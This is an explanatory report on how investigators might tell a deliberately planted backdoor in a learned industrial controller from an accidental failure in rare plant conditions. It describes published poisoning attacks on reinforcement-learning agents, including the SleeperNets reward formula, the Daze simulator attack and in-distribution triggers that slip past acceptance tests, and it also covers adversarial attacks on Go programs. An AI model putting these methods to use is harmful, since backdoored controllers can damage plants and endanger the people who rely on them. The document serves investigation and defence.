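# Telling planted backdoors from natural rare-state failures of learned controllers

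## What has to be decided when a learned controller fails?

A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote by hand. Like other control software, it repeatedly reads the sensors of a physical process (the plant) and sends commands to valves, pumps, fans or breakers for as long as the plant runs. Most learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well.

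When a learned controller does something dangerous, somebody has to find out why. With older software, an engineer can usually trace a bad command to the rule or setting that produced it. A trained network has no such rule or setting, because its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of fitted numbers. The explanation lies in what went into its training. Either an accident of training or a saboteur can leave a dangerous action in the controller, and operators in the control room may not be able to tell the difference.

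### How a learned controller is made and used

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments with a learned controller on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, which researchers ran with the building-management company Trane Technologies. The controller's observations were roughly fifty readings of the cooling plant, the weather and the cooling load. Its actions were target values, which it passed to an existing, trusted controller that operated the equipment; in other plants the learned controller moves the valve itself. The reward is the score, which here depended on energy use, within limits for comfort and safety. The policy is the trained function that turns observations into actions, and it is what the operator eventually installs.

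A policy also has to stay within the physical limits of the plant. *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers* (2025) explains that a policy learns these limits implicitly, by receiving poor rewards when its actions break them. Condenser water, for example, carries heat away from the chillers. If the policy sends very little of it on a day of high demand, the plant cannot get rid of the heat and the buildings warm up. The policy learns to avoid this only if it happens during training and lowers the reward.

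Researchers model this arrangement as a Markov decision process, M = (S, A, R, T, γ). S is the set of states the plant can be in, A the set of actions, R the reward for taking an action in a state, and T the probability that the action leads to each next state. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards.

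T usually comes from a simulator, because trial and error in an occupied building costs too much, as *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes. It can also come from logged operating data. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a controller of this kind that ran in a working data centre, with reported energy savings of 14–21%. A few systems learn from the plant itself. *From Data to Valves* (2026) presents a controller for cooling valves that uses no simulator and updates itself every night from the building's own data, inside a fixed safety envelope. Such a system is harder to investigate, because the policy that failed may differ from the one that ran the day before.

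A learned controller normally goes into service in stages. The plan in *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for data-centre cooling, starts with work on the benchmark itself, then moves to a small physical test rig, and then to "shadow mode", in which the policy computes commands from live sensor data but the system only logs them for comparison. Limited, supervised control of non-critical equipment comes next. In full service the policy runs in closed loop, so each command changes the plant and therefore the readings that produce the next command. One bad action can thus push the plant into even more unusual conditions.

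The best-documented recent case in heavy industry is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced that several reinforcement-learning agents now directly control acid gas removal there, which uses an amine solution to strip corrosive gases from the raw feed. Yokogawa trained and checked the agents in a simulator it had built of the plant, then connected them to the existing control system. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, the simulator tests covered a wide range of disturbances, and the plant kept its interlocks, the automatic protections that act regardless of the controller's commands. Yokogawa reports early reductions of 10–15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in power use. It also claims that the agents can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent".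 After a failure in a rare state, much would depend on which unfamiliar situations that claim covers.

Deployments like this are still uncommon. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) found very few studies of real industrial energy systems, and an earlier review of building control found that 11% of studies had reached a real building. Outsiders cannot always tell whether a controller is learned. The economics survey does not count Google's well-known data-centre cooling as reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it is.

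### Three explanations for one bad command

Suppose that a cooling controller cuts condenser water to a trickle on the hottest afternoon of the year, with one chiller out for repair. (The case is invented, but the hazard is the one in the chilled-water paper.)

Undertraining means that the policy had too little experience of a state to learn a safe action there. For example, training may have included hot days and chiller outages, but hardly ever both together. The policy then did not learn a good action for the combination, so it outputs whatever its fitted parameters happen to produce.

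Simulator error is an unintended difference between the training simulator and the plant. The policy may have practised the hot afternoon thousands of times, but the simulated plant shed its heat even with very little water flowing, so the policy learned a lesson that was true of the simulator but false of the real plant. In the notation above, the simulator's T differs from the building's.

A planted backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately put into the policy and that appears only in response to a trigger, which is an observation or a sequence of observations. The attacker plants it by poisoning, which means deliberately altering the training data, the rewards or the simulator. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea describe an adversary who intercepts training so that the agent reliably takes one particular action when it observes the trigger.

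*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this as a second decision process, M′, which the victim's agent solves without the victim's knowledge. M′ adds triggered states and changes the transitions and, in many attacks, the rewards. The attacker wants the policy to take a chosen action in triggered states and to perform about as well as an unpoisoned policy everywhere else. If it performs that well, an acceptance test that never shows the trigger will not find the backdoor.

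Their definition strictly separates triggered states from the ordinary states in S, which suits a trigger such as an odd pattern in a camera image. Someone attacking a plant might prefer an in-distribution trigger, made of conditions that can also occur in normal operation, such as a hot afternoon with a chiller out of service. Such a backdoor is hard to tell from a natural failure, because undertraining or simulator error could equally have caused the dangerous action in that state.

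The explanations can also overlap. Engineers have the fewest measurements of rare conditions, so a simulator is likely to be least accurate where the policy had the least training.

### What to exclude before blaming the training

All three explanations put the fault in the policy. Some more ordinary causes lie outside it, and it makes sense to rule them out first, because the evidence for them is in the plant and not in training records that may be months old or held by another company. That order is an inference from how the control loop works, and no study has tested it on a failed controller.

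A faulty sensor can make a sound policy act badly. If a stuck flow meter shows ample condenser water, cutting the flow may be reasonable given that reading, even though the building needs the water.

A live intruder can bypass the policy. In 2000 an attacker in Maroochy Shire, Australia, remotely manipulated sewage valves and released more than 250,000 gallons of raw sewage, according to Control Global's *There have been many publicly documented control system cyberattacks*. No learned controller was involved, but if an intruder did the same today at a plant with one, the policy could easily appear to be at fault unless somebody compared the commands it issued with those that reached the valves.

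An attacker can also exploit a weakness that was already there, without poisoning anything. Researchers call a trigger-like weakness in an unpoisoned model a natural backdoor. Control Global's *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?*, a practitioner's blog post, argues that accidental failures can serve as templates for attacks, because anyone who studies a plant upset that began with a failed sensor knows what to target and that physical consequences will follow. The post does not discuss learned controllers, but the same reasoning suggests that an attacker could read about one rare-state failure and recreate its conditions elsewhere, which would be an attack even though nobody had tampered with the controller's training.

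Investigators who find that an intruder falsified a sensor reading still have to decide whether the policy's training was poisoned. The false reading may have simply deceived the policy, or it may have triggered a backdoor planted, say, a year earlier. If an unpoisoned version of the policy would have reacted to the reading in the same way, a backdoor is not needed to explain the event.

### Cause, intent and author

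Investigators who trace a failure back to training still have three questions to answer, which people tend to confuse. The first is which ingredient of training (data, reward, simulator, settings or chance) produced the dangerous action. The second is whether anyone altered that ingredient on purpose. The third is who altered it.

The attack of Rathbun and colleagues shows that evidence about the cause of a failure may not establish intent. They study a developer who releases a working simulator with a hidden change in it. At chosen moments, the change makes the simulator carry out a different action from the one the agent picked, so that the agent loses reward if it disobeys the trigger. It does not alter the simulated physics, and it neither reads nor changes the rewards. If an investigator retrained the controller on a clean simulator and the failure disappeared, that would be strong evidence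 that the original simulator caused it. An accidental bug in the simulator would produce the same result, so the test would not show whether anyone intended the failure.

Suppose next that someone finds altered code with no plausible innocent purpose. The change was then fairly clearly deliberate, but anybody with access could have made it. Rathbun and colleagues name both simulator developers and cloud-computing providers as possible culprits. An outsider who broke into either company, or a single employee acting alone, would leave the same altered code.

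Corrupt data raise the same difficulty. *From Data to Valves* sets a provable limit on how much any single corrupt reading can influence its forecasting component. The limit holds whether a worn sensor or a saboteur produced the reading, which is useful in a defence. It also shows why the harm from a corrupt reading is a poor guide to whether anyone intended it.

### Why the answer matters

The most immediate reason to identify the cause is that the repair depends on it. If the policy was undertrained, it needs more practice in the state where it failed. If the simulator was wrong, more practice would reinforce the error, so the engineers must correct the simulator first. If training was poisoned, the owner must replace whatever was altered and suspect everything else that came from the same source or passed through the same hands. Retraining with the old materials could reintroduce the backdoor.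 None of these repairs requires knowing who was responsible, and the plant can often return to service, perhaps under its old controller, before that is settled.

Liability depends much more on who caused the failure and whether they intended it. A supplier that left a foreseeable condition out of training is responsible for the quality of its work. A supplier that bought a sabotaged simulator may be a victim too, although its customer can fairly ask why nobody checked it. How the supplier and customer would divide the loss depends on the contract and the country.

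Other sites with learned controllers need an answer quickly, and the number of such sites is growing. In November 2026 Yokogawa began to sell a version of its CENTUM control system with AI control as a standard function, which it announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news summary, puts the number of CENTUM systems deployed since 1975 at more than 30,000. Only some of those will run a learned controller, and a policy trained on a simulator of one plant will rarely suit another, so sites are more likely to share an algorithm, a training tool or part of a simulator than a whole policy.

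When sites do share a policy, an accidental weakness will tend to cause failures at one site after another, as the weather and equipment happen to produce the rare state. An attacker with a backdoor can choose when to trigger the failure, and can possibly trigger it at many sites at once. An operator who suspects a backdoor therefore has reason to take the policy out of service everywhere before the investigation is finished. That would be an expensive overreaction if the cause were a gap in the training of a single plant's controller.

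The remaining reason to tell a backdoor from a natural failure is that a hostile act calls for a different response, and a mistake either way does harm. For more than a year, according to Control Global, Iranian staff mistook the damage that the Stuxnet malware did to their nuclear centrifuges for equipment trouble, which let the attack continue. The opposite mistake is to accuse a supplier, an employee or a foreign state of sabotage when the cause was a bug in a simulator.

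### Has anyone confirmed a case?

Brief web searches in late 2026 found no publicly confirmed field failure traced to poisoning of a learned controller. They could have missed an obscure report or a case that a company kept to itself.

The existing examples are research demonstrations rather than incidents. Rathbun and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot in a poisoned simulator and made it accelerate into a collision at a mock intersection, which they describe as the first transfer of such a backdoor to real robotic hardware. *BADControl* is closer to plant control in one respect, because it attacks two standard kinds of industrial controller, proportional-integral-derivative and linear-quadratic. The attacker alters data so that the controlled system responds as strongly as possible to a trigger signal at one chosen frequency.

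Incident collections add little. A mid-year roundup from the AI Incident Database (2026) grouped 18 entries under physical-world autonomy, robotics and safety. Its description of the group lists robotaxis, delivery robots, driver assistance and autonomous vessels, but not process plants. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) records data poisoning as a real and harmful practice, but the targets are language models and other generative systems.

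The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried such an attack. Few learned controllers run real plants, so there have been few chances to attack one and few failures to investigate. A successful backdoor with an in-distribution trigger would also look like an ordinary accident, and an operator who fixed the controller by retraining it on new data might never discover the backdoor.

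## How do learned controllers fail in rare states without an attacker?

Learned controllers can fail dangerously without an attacker, and an investigator needs to know what those failures look like before calling one suspicious. A policy can acquire a dangerous action by accident in at least four ways: training never included the state, the network extrapolated badly from its training data, the reward left out the hazard, or the simulator misrepresented the plant's behaviour in that state.

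The robotics paper *Physical AI* (2026) similarly sorts the differences between simulation and reality into gaps in what training covered, what counted as success, and how the simulated world moved.

### How often training misses a rare state

Controllers usually train in episodes, which are separate practice runs such as one simulated day. If a state occurs with probability p in each episode, and the episodes are independent, the chance that n episodes never include it is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−pn) for small p. If p is one in a million, a million episodes have about a 37% chance of missing the state. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about three million episodes, and even then the policy may encounter the state only once or twice, which provides little training data.

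The p in this formula is the probability in the training simulator, which may differ from the probability in the real plant. In the invented cooling failure from the previous section, suppose the simulator draws extreme heat in one episode out of 500 and, independently, a chiller outage in one out of 200. The two then coincide once in 100,000 episodes on average, and a run of 50,000 episodes has a 61% chance of never combining them. In a real building the combination could easily be more common, since hot weather puts more load on the chillers and may help to break them. Engineers can raise p by starting some episodes in the rare state.

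The policy's own actions also affect which states the plant reaches. A controller that saves energy by running close to a limit will reach conditions that rarely appear in a cautious operator's logs. *Physical AI* makes the general point that training data must include the states the deployed policy reaches.

Some published training runs are far shorter than a million episodes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) describes a controller that sets generator output to stop failures from spreading across a simulated grid. Its training lasted 300 episodes, and its test another 1,000. A state that occurs on average once in 1,000 episodes would have a 74% chance of not appearing in training and a 27% chance of not appearing in training or testing.

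### Why a good average score can hide the gap

The grid study also shows how little an average score can reveal. On the larger of its two grids, which has 118 buses (the junctions where lines meet), the learned controller won 97.8% of its test episodes. A fixed rule that ran every generator at half its maximum output won 97.0%. Since a trivial setting was good enough in nearly all of the test episodes, the score reveals very little about how the controller handles the hard ones. Scores can be much lower in harder scenarios. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for grid control, reports average survival rates of 6%, 7% and 15% for three standard algorithms on one of its 118-bus tasks. The tasks differ, so the figures do not rank the controllers, but they show how much a score depends on the choice of test scenarios.

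Rare failures barely change a policy's average score. If a policy scores 100 in an ordinary episode and zero in one that ends in disaster, one disaster in 110,000 episodes lowers the mean by less than a thousandth of a point. Counting failures is better, but it takes many tests. After n independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A policy that completes a thousand episodes without failing could therefore still fail about once every 330 episodes.

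The figure of one in 110,000 comes from *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, in which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated agents at DeepMind either to drive a car around randomly generated tracks or to keep a humanoid body with 21 degrees of freedom from falling over. After just under 300,000 training episodes, the median humanoid agent still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, a tester who picked starting positions at random would have needed more episodes than the training had used.

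The team then tried a guided search. Agents fall much more often earlier in training, so they used records of those falls to train a second network to predict which starting positions are dangerous. They tested the finished agent on the positions with the highest predicted risk. The median search found a fall after 33 episodes, about 3,100 times faster than random testing. On the driving task, the median search needed 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

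They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in training. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so a tester had no basis for choosing between them, but the guided search revealed that some were much less reliable than others. The search only used starting positions that the training distribution could produce, so the agents failed within the range of conditions they had trained for. Showing that training covered a state is therefore not enough to show that the policy learned to handle it.

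As Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, the method depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to how its weaker predecessors failed. More recent work relies on similar assumptions. According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), researchers usually estimate the risk of rare events either by testing more of the inputs likely to cause failure and reweighting the results, or by extrapolating from milder events. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) extrapolates during training, fitting a curve to losses above a high threshold to estimate even larger ones. Extrapolation seems reasonable for a boiler that gets gradually hotter as conditions worsen. It would probably miss a policy that behaves well until a certain combination of readings makes it shut a valve, because there would be no milder events to extrapolate from.

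### What the network does beyond its data

A standard policy network outputs an action for any set of readings, even readings very different from its training data. In an unfamiliar state, that action depends on how the fitted function happens to extrapolate, and it can be badly wrong even in an otherwise excellent system.

The best-studied examples come from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program purely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned mostly by playing against itself. Training the attacking program took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacking program got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was set to play better than the best humans, but it lost to human amateurs,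 so it plainly wasn't winning by general skill. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

As far as anyone knows, nobody planted this weakness. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had studied its play, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness.

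Repair was difficult. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. This defeated the original attack almost completely, but the attacker won 47% of games after Wang and colleagues trained it further. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that a KataGo version from May 2024, with more than twice as much of this extra training, still lost 56% of games to a new attacker that made a larger ring.

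Tseng and colleagues tried two repairs of their own. First, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The final attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo searched very deeply. A new attacker, which used less than 5% as much computing as the defended program, won 81% at a shallower setting but only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as many positions. Second, they replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a quite different design, and trained it from scratch. It lost 78% of games to an adapted version of the ring attack.

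These results do not carry over directly to a plant. A Go opponent steers the game towards the weak position on purpose, while a plant would have to get there through weather, equipment faults and its controller's own actions. So they say nothing about how often a pumping station would run into such a state. What they do establish is that an unpoisoned policy can have a severe, reproducible weakness that someone else can exploit at will, and that extra practice on known examples may leave close relatives of those examples unrepaired. (Natural backdoors in image classifiers raise the same problem, and a later section takes them up with the inspection of trained networks.)

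### Overvalued actions in logged data

Extrapolation is particularly harmful when a controller learns entirely from old operating records. Many algorithms learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s. They adjust each estimate towards a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. The maximum is taken over every action a′ available in s′, including actions that nobody has tried in that state.

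Taking a maximum favours actions whose values the network has overestimated. Suppose that ten valve settings are equally good, and that each estimate has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 units too high on average. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses Jensen's inequality to show more generally that the expected maximum of the estimates is at least as large as the true maximum. It adds that errors may vary far more where data are scarce, which makes the overestimate larger in rare states. The inflated value then spreads through the training target to earlier states, including ones the data cover well.

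In ordinary reinforcement learning this error tends to correct itself, because the agent tries the overvalued action, receives a poor reward and lowers its estimate. An agent that learns only from logs can't correct the error this way because it never tries the action. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named this problem extrapolation error and demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data, but only one of them acted in the simulation to generate that data. The other agent did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent trained on a million steps of expert behaviour soon began to prefer actions the expert had never taken. Its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task.

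Plant logs are risky training data for the same reason. Competent operators do not run a cooling system with too little water on a hot day, so their logs do not show what happens when someone does. An algorithm trained on those logs has no data to correct an overestimate of that action's value.

*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, by Durkin, Stolte and colleagues at Imperial College London and Shell (2025), examines this problem in chemical plants. The team favours learning from historical data because accurate simulators are expensive and unavailable for most plants. They tested the approach on a simulated polymerisation reactor, using logs from conventional controllers, during start-up and two kinds of product change. One of their algorithms never evaluates actions missing from the logs, which avoids the worst overestimates of their value.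 The learned controllers still had trouble holding the reactor exactly at its target, so the researchers added a second learned model that corrects each action before it reaches the plant. With that correction, control stayed stable in all three scenarios. However, staying close to logged actions cannot help much in a state that never appears in the logs.

### A reward that leaves out a hazard

A policy may have plenty of experience of a state and still learn a dangerous action there, because the reward doesn't penalize it. Suppose a pumping station's controller is rewarded for saving electricity and keeping a tank near its proper level. Stopping a pump abruptly saves a little power. This does no damage at ordinary flows, but at a very high flow it sends a pressure surge down the pipe and can burst it. Because the reward doesn't include pressure, an abrupt stop scores equally well in both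 cases, so the policy learns to stop the pump abruptly at any flow, and more training only makes it do so more consistently.

*Physical AI* calls the equivalent problem in robotics an objective gap. For example, a robot inserts a part to the right depth and the simulator counts a success, but the part comes loose in a real fixture. The paper proposes auditing the simulator's definition of success against physical outcomes, which works best for frequent outcomes. An audit of the pumping station would need records of high-flow stops, and there may be none before the pipe bursts.

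A hazard can also be penalised in the reward and have almost no effect on what the controller learns. If a burst pipe carries a penalty of 10,000 points but occurs once in a million episodes, the average penalty is a hundredth of a point per episode, less than the reward for a very small saving in electricity. A policy that can recognise the high-flow state should still learn to treat it differently. But if the network does not distinguish that state from ordinary ones, it learns to take the action that saves electricity in all of them.

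One response is to train for the worst outcomes rather than the average. *Every minute counts* (2026) compares the two for a controller that decides when a simulated wind farm should hold back production. Two risk-averse versions of the controller reduced overshoots by 16% and 27% on average, but most of the overshoots remained.

When reward designers leave out a hazard, the policy can fail even though it practised enough and the simulated plant may have behaved correctly. This failure does not fit neatly under undertraining or simulator error. An attacker who tampered with the reward could produce the same omission.

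### A simulator that is wrong where it matters

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real systems, from the performance gap, the difference in how well a given policy performs in each. Every simulator has a reality gap, but a policy can perform equally well in both systems if its actions do not depend on the inaccurate parts of the simulation.

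Training tends to make learned controllers depend on the parts of the simulator that are wrong. If the simulator exaggerates the benefit of an action, the policy scores well when it tries the action, takes it more often, and so practises more in the region where the simulator is wrong. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls this simulator exploitation and treats it as practically inevitable. It happens for the same reason that untried actions are overvalued, because the search for the highest score picks out errors that make actions look better than they are. An error that makes a safe action look bad does less harm, since the policy only wastes some energy by avoiding that action.

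Physical details that rarely matter can cause such errors. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) notes that most simulators assume actions take effect immediately, while real mechanical parts introduce delays. If a valve takes thirty seconds to open, the delay would matter little during normal operation but could matter a great deal during a sudden loss of cooling.

In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), researchers trained a controller for a robotic fish in a simplified simulator, where the forces from the water did not depend on earlier motion. Such a model cannot distinguish a large, slow stroke from a small, fast flutter. Without constraints, the policy settled on the flutter, although the researchers had fitted the model only to moderate strokes. They restricted the policy to the kind of motion their data covered. They never ran the unconstrained policy on the real fish,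 and they acknowledge that they have not shown it would have failed there.

The usual checks on a simulator may not predict whether it will produce a good policy. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined a neural network simulator trained to predict the motion of a four-legged robot. Two ways of training it looked better on one-step predictions, but their errors were 2.0 and 2.6 times as large after two seconds. Singh then adjusted 18 copies of the published simulator with data from a separate physics model. All 18 predicted that model's physics better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed in the physics model.

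The data used to train Singh's simulators also lacked the dangerous event. The published recording covers 200 seconds of steady trotting and contains no falls. Every simulator that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that either fell or stood still in the physics model. The missing falls are probably not the only reason, and the whole study took place in simulation with one robot and one gait. Still, a plant simulator fitted to years of smooth operation would also lack examples of dangerous events.

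Learned controllers can also transfer well to a real plant. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained a heating controller in a digital twin, a simulator built to match one particular house, then installed it in that occupied house without further training. It kept the rooms within the prescribed comfort limits for part of a heating season. This is good evidence that the controller works in ordinary winter weather, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle a once-in-twenty-years cold spell, which a one-season trial would almost certainly miss.

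*Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise finds that learned controllers can be sensitive to differences between the model and the physical system. It also cites successful transfers from crude simulators whose settings engineers varied at random during training. This technique helps when the real plant lies within the range of variation, but it does little about physical effects that the simulator leaves out.

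### What each mechanism predicts

The four mechanisms should produce different results when engineers replay the failure or retrain the controller. Retraining normally uses a new random seed, the number that determines the network's starting parameters and the random choices made in training. The predictions below are inferences from how each mechanism works, and no known study has compared all four on one plant controller.

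| Mechanism | Retraining with new seeds | Replaying the state in a simulator | More training on the same materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training missed the state | The action probably varies between copies | The simulated plant also gets into trouble, and the score falls | Helps if the new practice includes the state |
| Logged data led to an overvalued action | Some overvalued action is likely to return, perhaps a different one | An accurate simulator shows a far worse result than the policy's own estimate | Does not help without new data |
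| The reward left out the hazard | The action returns in most copies | The simulated plant may suffer harm, but the score stays high | Does not help |
| The training simulator was wrong | The action returns in most copies | The training simulator shows a safe result that the real plant contradicts | Strengthens the dependence on the error |

The random seed alone can make a considerable difference to how a controller behaves. In the wind-farm study, some seeds produced controllers that overshot much more often than others. The risk-averse training cut overshoots by up to half for the worst controllers and barely changed the best. If a dangerous action appears in two out of ten retrained controllers, chance in training is plausibly part of the explanation.

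A failure that appears in every trained copy is not necessarily a sign of tampering, since every copy would also learn from an honest mistake in the reward or the simulator. (A later section describes a further test for telling an accidental simulator fault from a deliberate one.) Evidence from Go suggests that failures caused by missing experience can also recur, when the training method steers every copy away from the same situations. The ring weakness appeared in several separately developed programs and in two kinds of network, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause.

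However, the weakness may not recur in exactly the same states. Without adaptation, the original attack on KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, 3.5% against ELF OpenGo and 2.5% against the vision transformer. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% of games against it. Similarly, an investigator who retrained a failed controller and tested it only in the exact state from the plant's logs could wrongly conclude that the weakness had gone when it had moved to slightly different readings.

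## How can a planted backdoor look like the same failure?

A planted backdoor can imitate most of the accidents in the previous section, depending on what the attacker changed. Tampering with rewards resembles a reward that left out a hazard, and tampering with the simulator resembles an accidental simulator error. If the attacker changes the finished network, retraining will produce sound controllers, and the failed one will look like the result of an unlucky training run. These comparisons are inferences from how the published attacks work. Researchers have demonstrated the attacks mostly on video games and simulated robots, and no known study has tried to distinguish them from accidents on a plant controller.

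### Altered rewards and observations

TrojDRL, which Kiourti and colleagues published in 2020, was one of the first backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning. In a small share of training steps, the attacker adds a trigger to the agent's observation, such as a grey patch in the corner of a video game's screen, and overwrites the reward. The agent receives +1 for the action the attacker wants (the target action) and −1 for any other.

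*SleeperNets* (Rathbun and colleagues) uses two small decision problems to show that a fixed reward like this does not always work. In one, ignoring the trigger leads to later rewards that outweigh the bonus for obeying it, so the agent never learns to obey. In the other, the agent can reach its goal by a fast route or a slow one that offers more chances to meet the trigger and collect the bonus, so it learns to take the slow route even when no trigger is present. A crude attack can therefore noticeably affect a controller's everyday performance.

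SleeperNets avoids both problems by calculating a separate reward for each triggered state. In its theoretical form, the altered reward is

r′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

where a⁺ is the target action, the first term is 1 if the agent took that action and 0 otherwise, and V(s′) is the total future reward the agent can expect from the next state. An agent judges an action by its immediate reward plus γV(s′). The future therefore cancels out, leaving 1 for obeying and 0 for anything else. A second correction, to the reward for the step that leads into the triggered state, keeps the trigger from affecting behaviour elsewhere. The attacker estimates V from completed episodes, so the tampering happens after an episode ends and before the agent learns from it.

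The formula implies that making a harmful action the target puts conspicuous rewards in the training data. Suppose that cutting the condenser water leaves the cooling controller with a discounted future reward of −500. The attacker has to offset those 500 points to make the cut worthwhile, so the training data will contain a reward of 501 at the step where the controller cut the water. Anyone who has the original reward code can recompute the reward for every logged step and list the steps that do not match. In their later paper on simulators, Rathbun and colleagues point out that such checks are fairly easy, because a reward is a single number and usually follows fixed rules.

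The check needs detailed records, though. SleeperNets poisoned less than 0.05% of training steps in its published tests, so the poisoning could easily go unnoticed in a log that keeps only each episode's average score. SleeperNets also assumes that the attacker has broken into the machine that runs the training. If investigators rerun the original code on another machine, the malware will be absent and the dangerous action will probably not return, so they could blame the failure on an unlucky random seed.

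*UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a more adaptable version of reward poisoning, in which the attacker adjusts the false reward during training. The attacker raises it when the agent ignores the trigger and lowers it when ordinary performance suffers. The poisoning starts only after an initial pause, because an agent that encounters the easy hidden task too early may neglect its real one. Records from the first part of such a training run would be clean.

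Across 13 combinations of task and training algorithm, UNIDOOR's attacks succeeded 85% of the time on average, with individual results ranging from 62% to 98.5%. The backdoors could be very destructive even though each controlled only a single action. With the trigger kept on, a policy that had balanced a pole for an average of 495 steps dropped it after about 10. A simulated moon lander's average score fell from 238 to −859, far below that of a policy acting at random. A score worse than random suggests that the policy learned a wrong action, rather than merely failing to learn a good one. The wrong action may not have been taught deliberately, since a policy trained on a badly designed reward can also do worse than random.

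### An altered simulator

Rathbun and colleagues published Daze, the simulator attack from the first section, in February 2026. It does not change the reward function, so recomputing the rewards would not reveal the attack.

The simulator behaves normally most of the time, but occasionally it shows the agent an observation that contains the trigger. If the agent responds with the target action, or something close to it, the simulator skips the step and returns the same situation without the trigger. If the agent does anything else, it enters what Rathbun and colleagues call a dazed state, in which the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps. The further the agent's action was from the target, the longer this lasts.

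Random commands are bad for nearly any robot or plant, so a dazed agent, which acts at random, scores poorly under its owner's reward function. An agent loses no reward by obeying the trigger, so training it to maximize reward teaches it to obey. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, as long as acting at random is never the best choice, every optimal policy for the altered problem takes the target action in all triggered states. They also prove that such a policy is optimal for the original task.

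Real training only approximates an optimal policy, so the researchers tested Daze on three standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo and on simulated versions of two robot tasks. They trained with five random seeds per task and showed the trigger in 1% of training steps. An attack counted as successful in a state if every part of the agent's action came within 0.2 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the table, the return is the average total reward when no trigger is present, with the standard deviation in brackets.

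| Task | Attack success | Return after Daze | Return without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 92.4% | 1,627.8 (100.0) | 1,736.3 (95.2) |
| Hopper (hopping on one leg) | 94.1% | 2,321.5 (344.8) | 2,085.4 (287.0) |
| Reacher (moving an arm to a point) | 98.5% | −5.1 (0.7) | −5.4 (1.5) |
| Intersection (crossing without a collision) | 92.3% | 226.7 (14.2) | 238.4 (2.1) |
| Waiter (carrying a ball on a plate) | 93.2% | 392.7 (89.1) | 441.3 (19.1) |

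On the three MuJoCo tasks, the poisoned policies performed about as well as the clean ones, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The results on the robot tasks are less clear, because the poisoned policies scored 5% and 11% lower on average and varied much more from seed to seed. Someone who had trained many clean controllers for the same task might notice a poisoned one, but a customer who received a single controller would have nothing to compare it with.

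Rathbun and colleagues also used an easy kind of trigger in the MuJoCo experiments, an extra input added to the agent's observations as a flag. An attacker at a pumping station would seldom have a spare sensor channel to use this way, so the success rates do not show how well Daze would work if the trigger were a hot afternoon with a chiller out of service.

For the robot tasks, the trigger was an object in the camera's view. The team transferred both policies to real machines and hung a plus-shaped piece of foam in front of them. One test ended in the collision at the mock intersection mentioned earlier. In the other, a Fetch robot that normally carried the ball carefully to a table turned sharply left, crashed and dropped it. The evidence consists of videos and speed plots from a few runs, so it doesn't give a success rate on real hardware.

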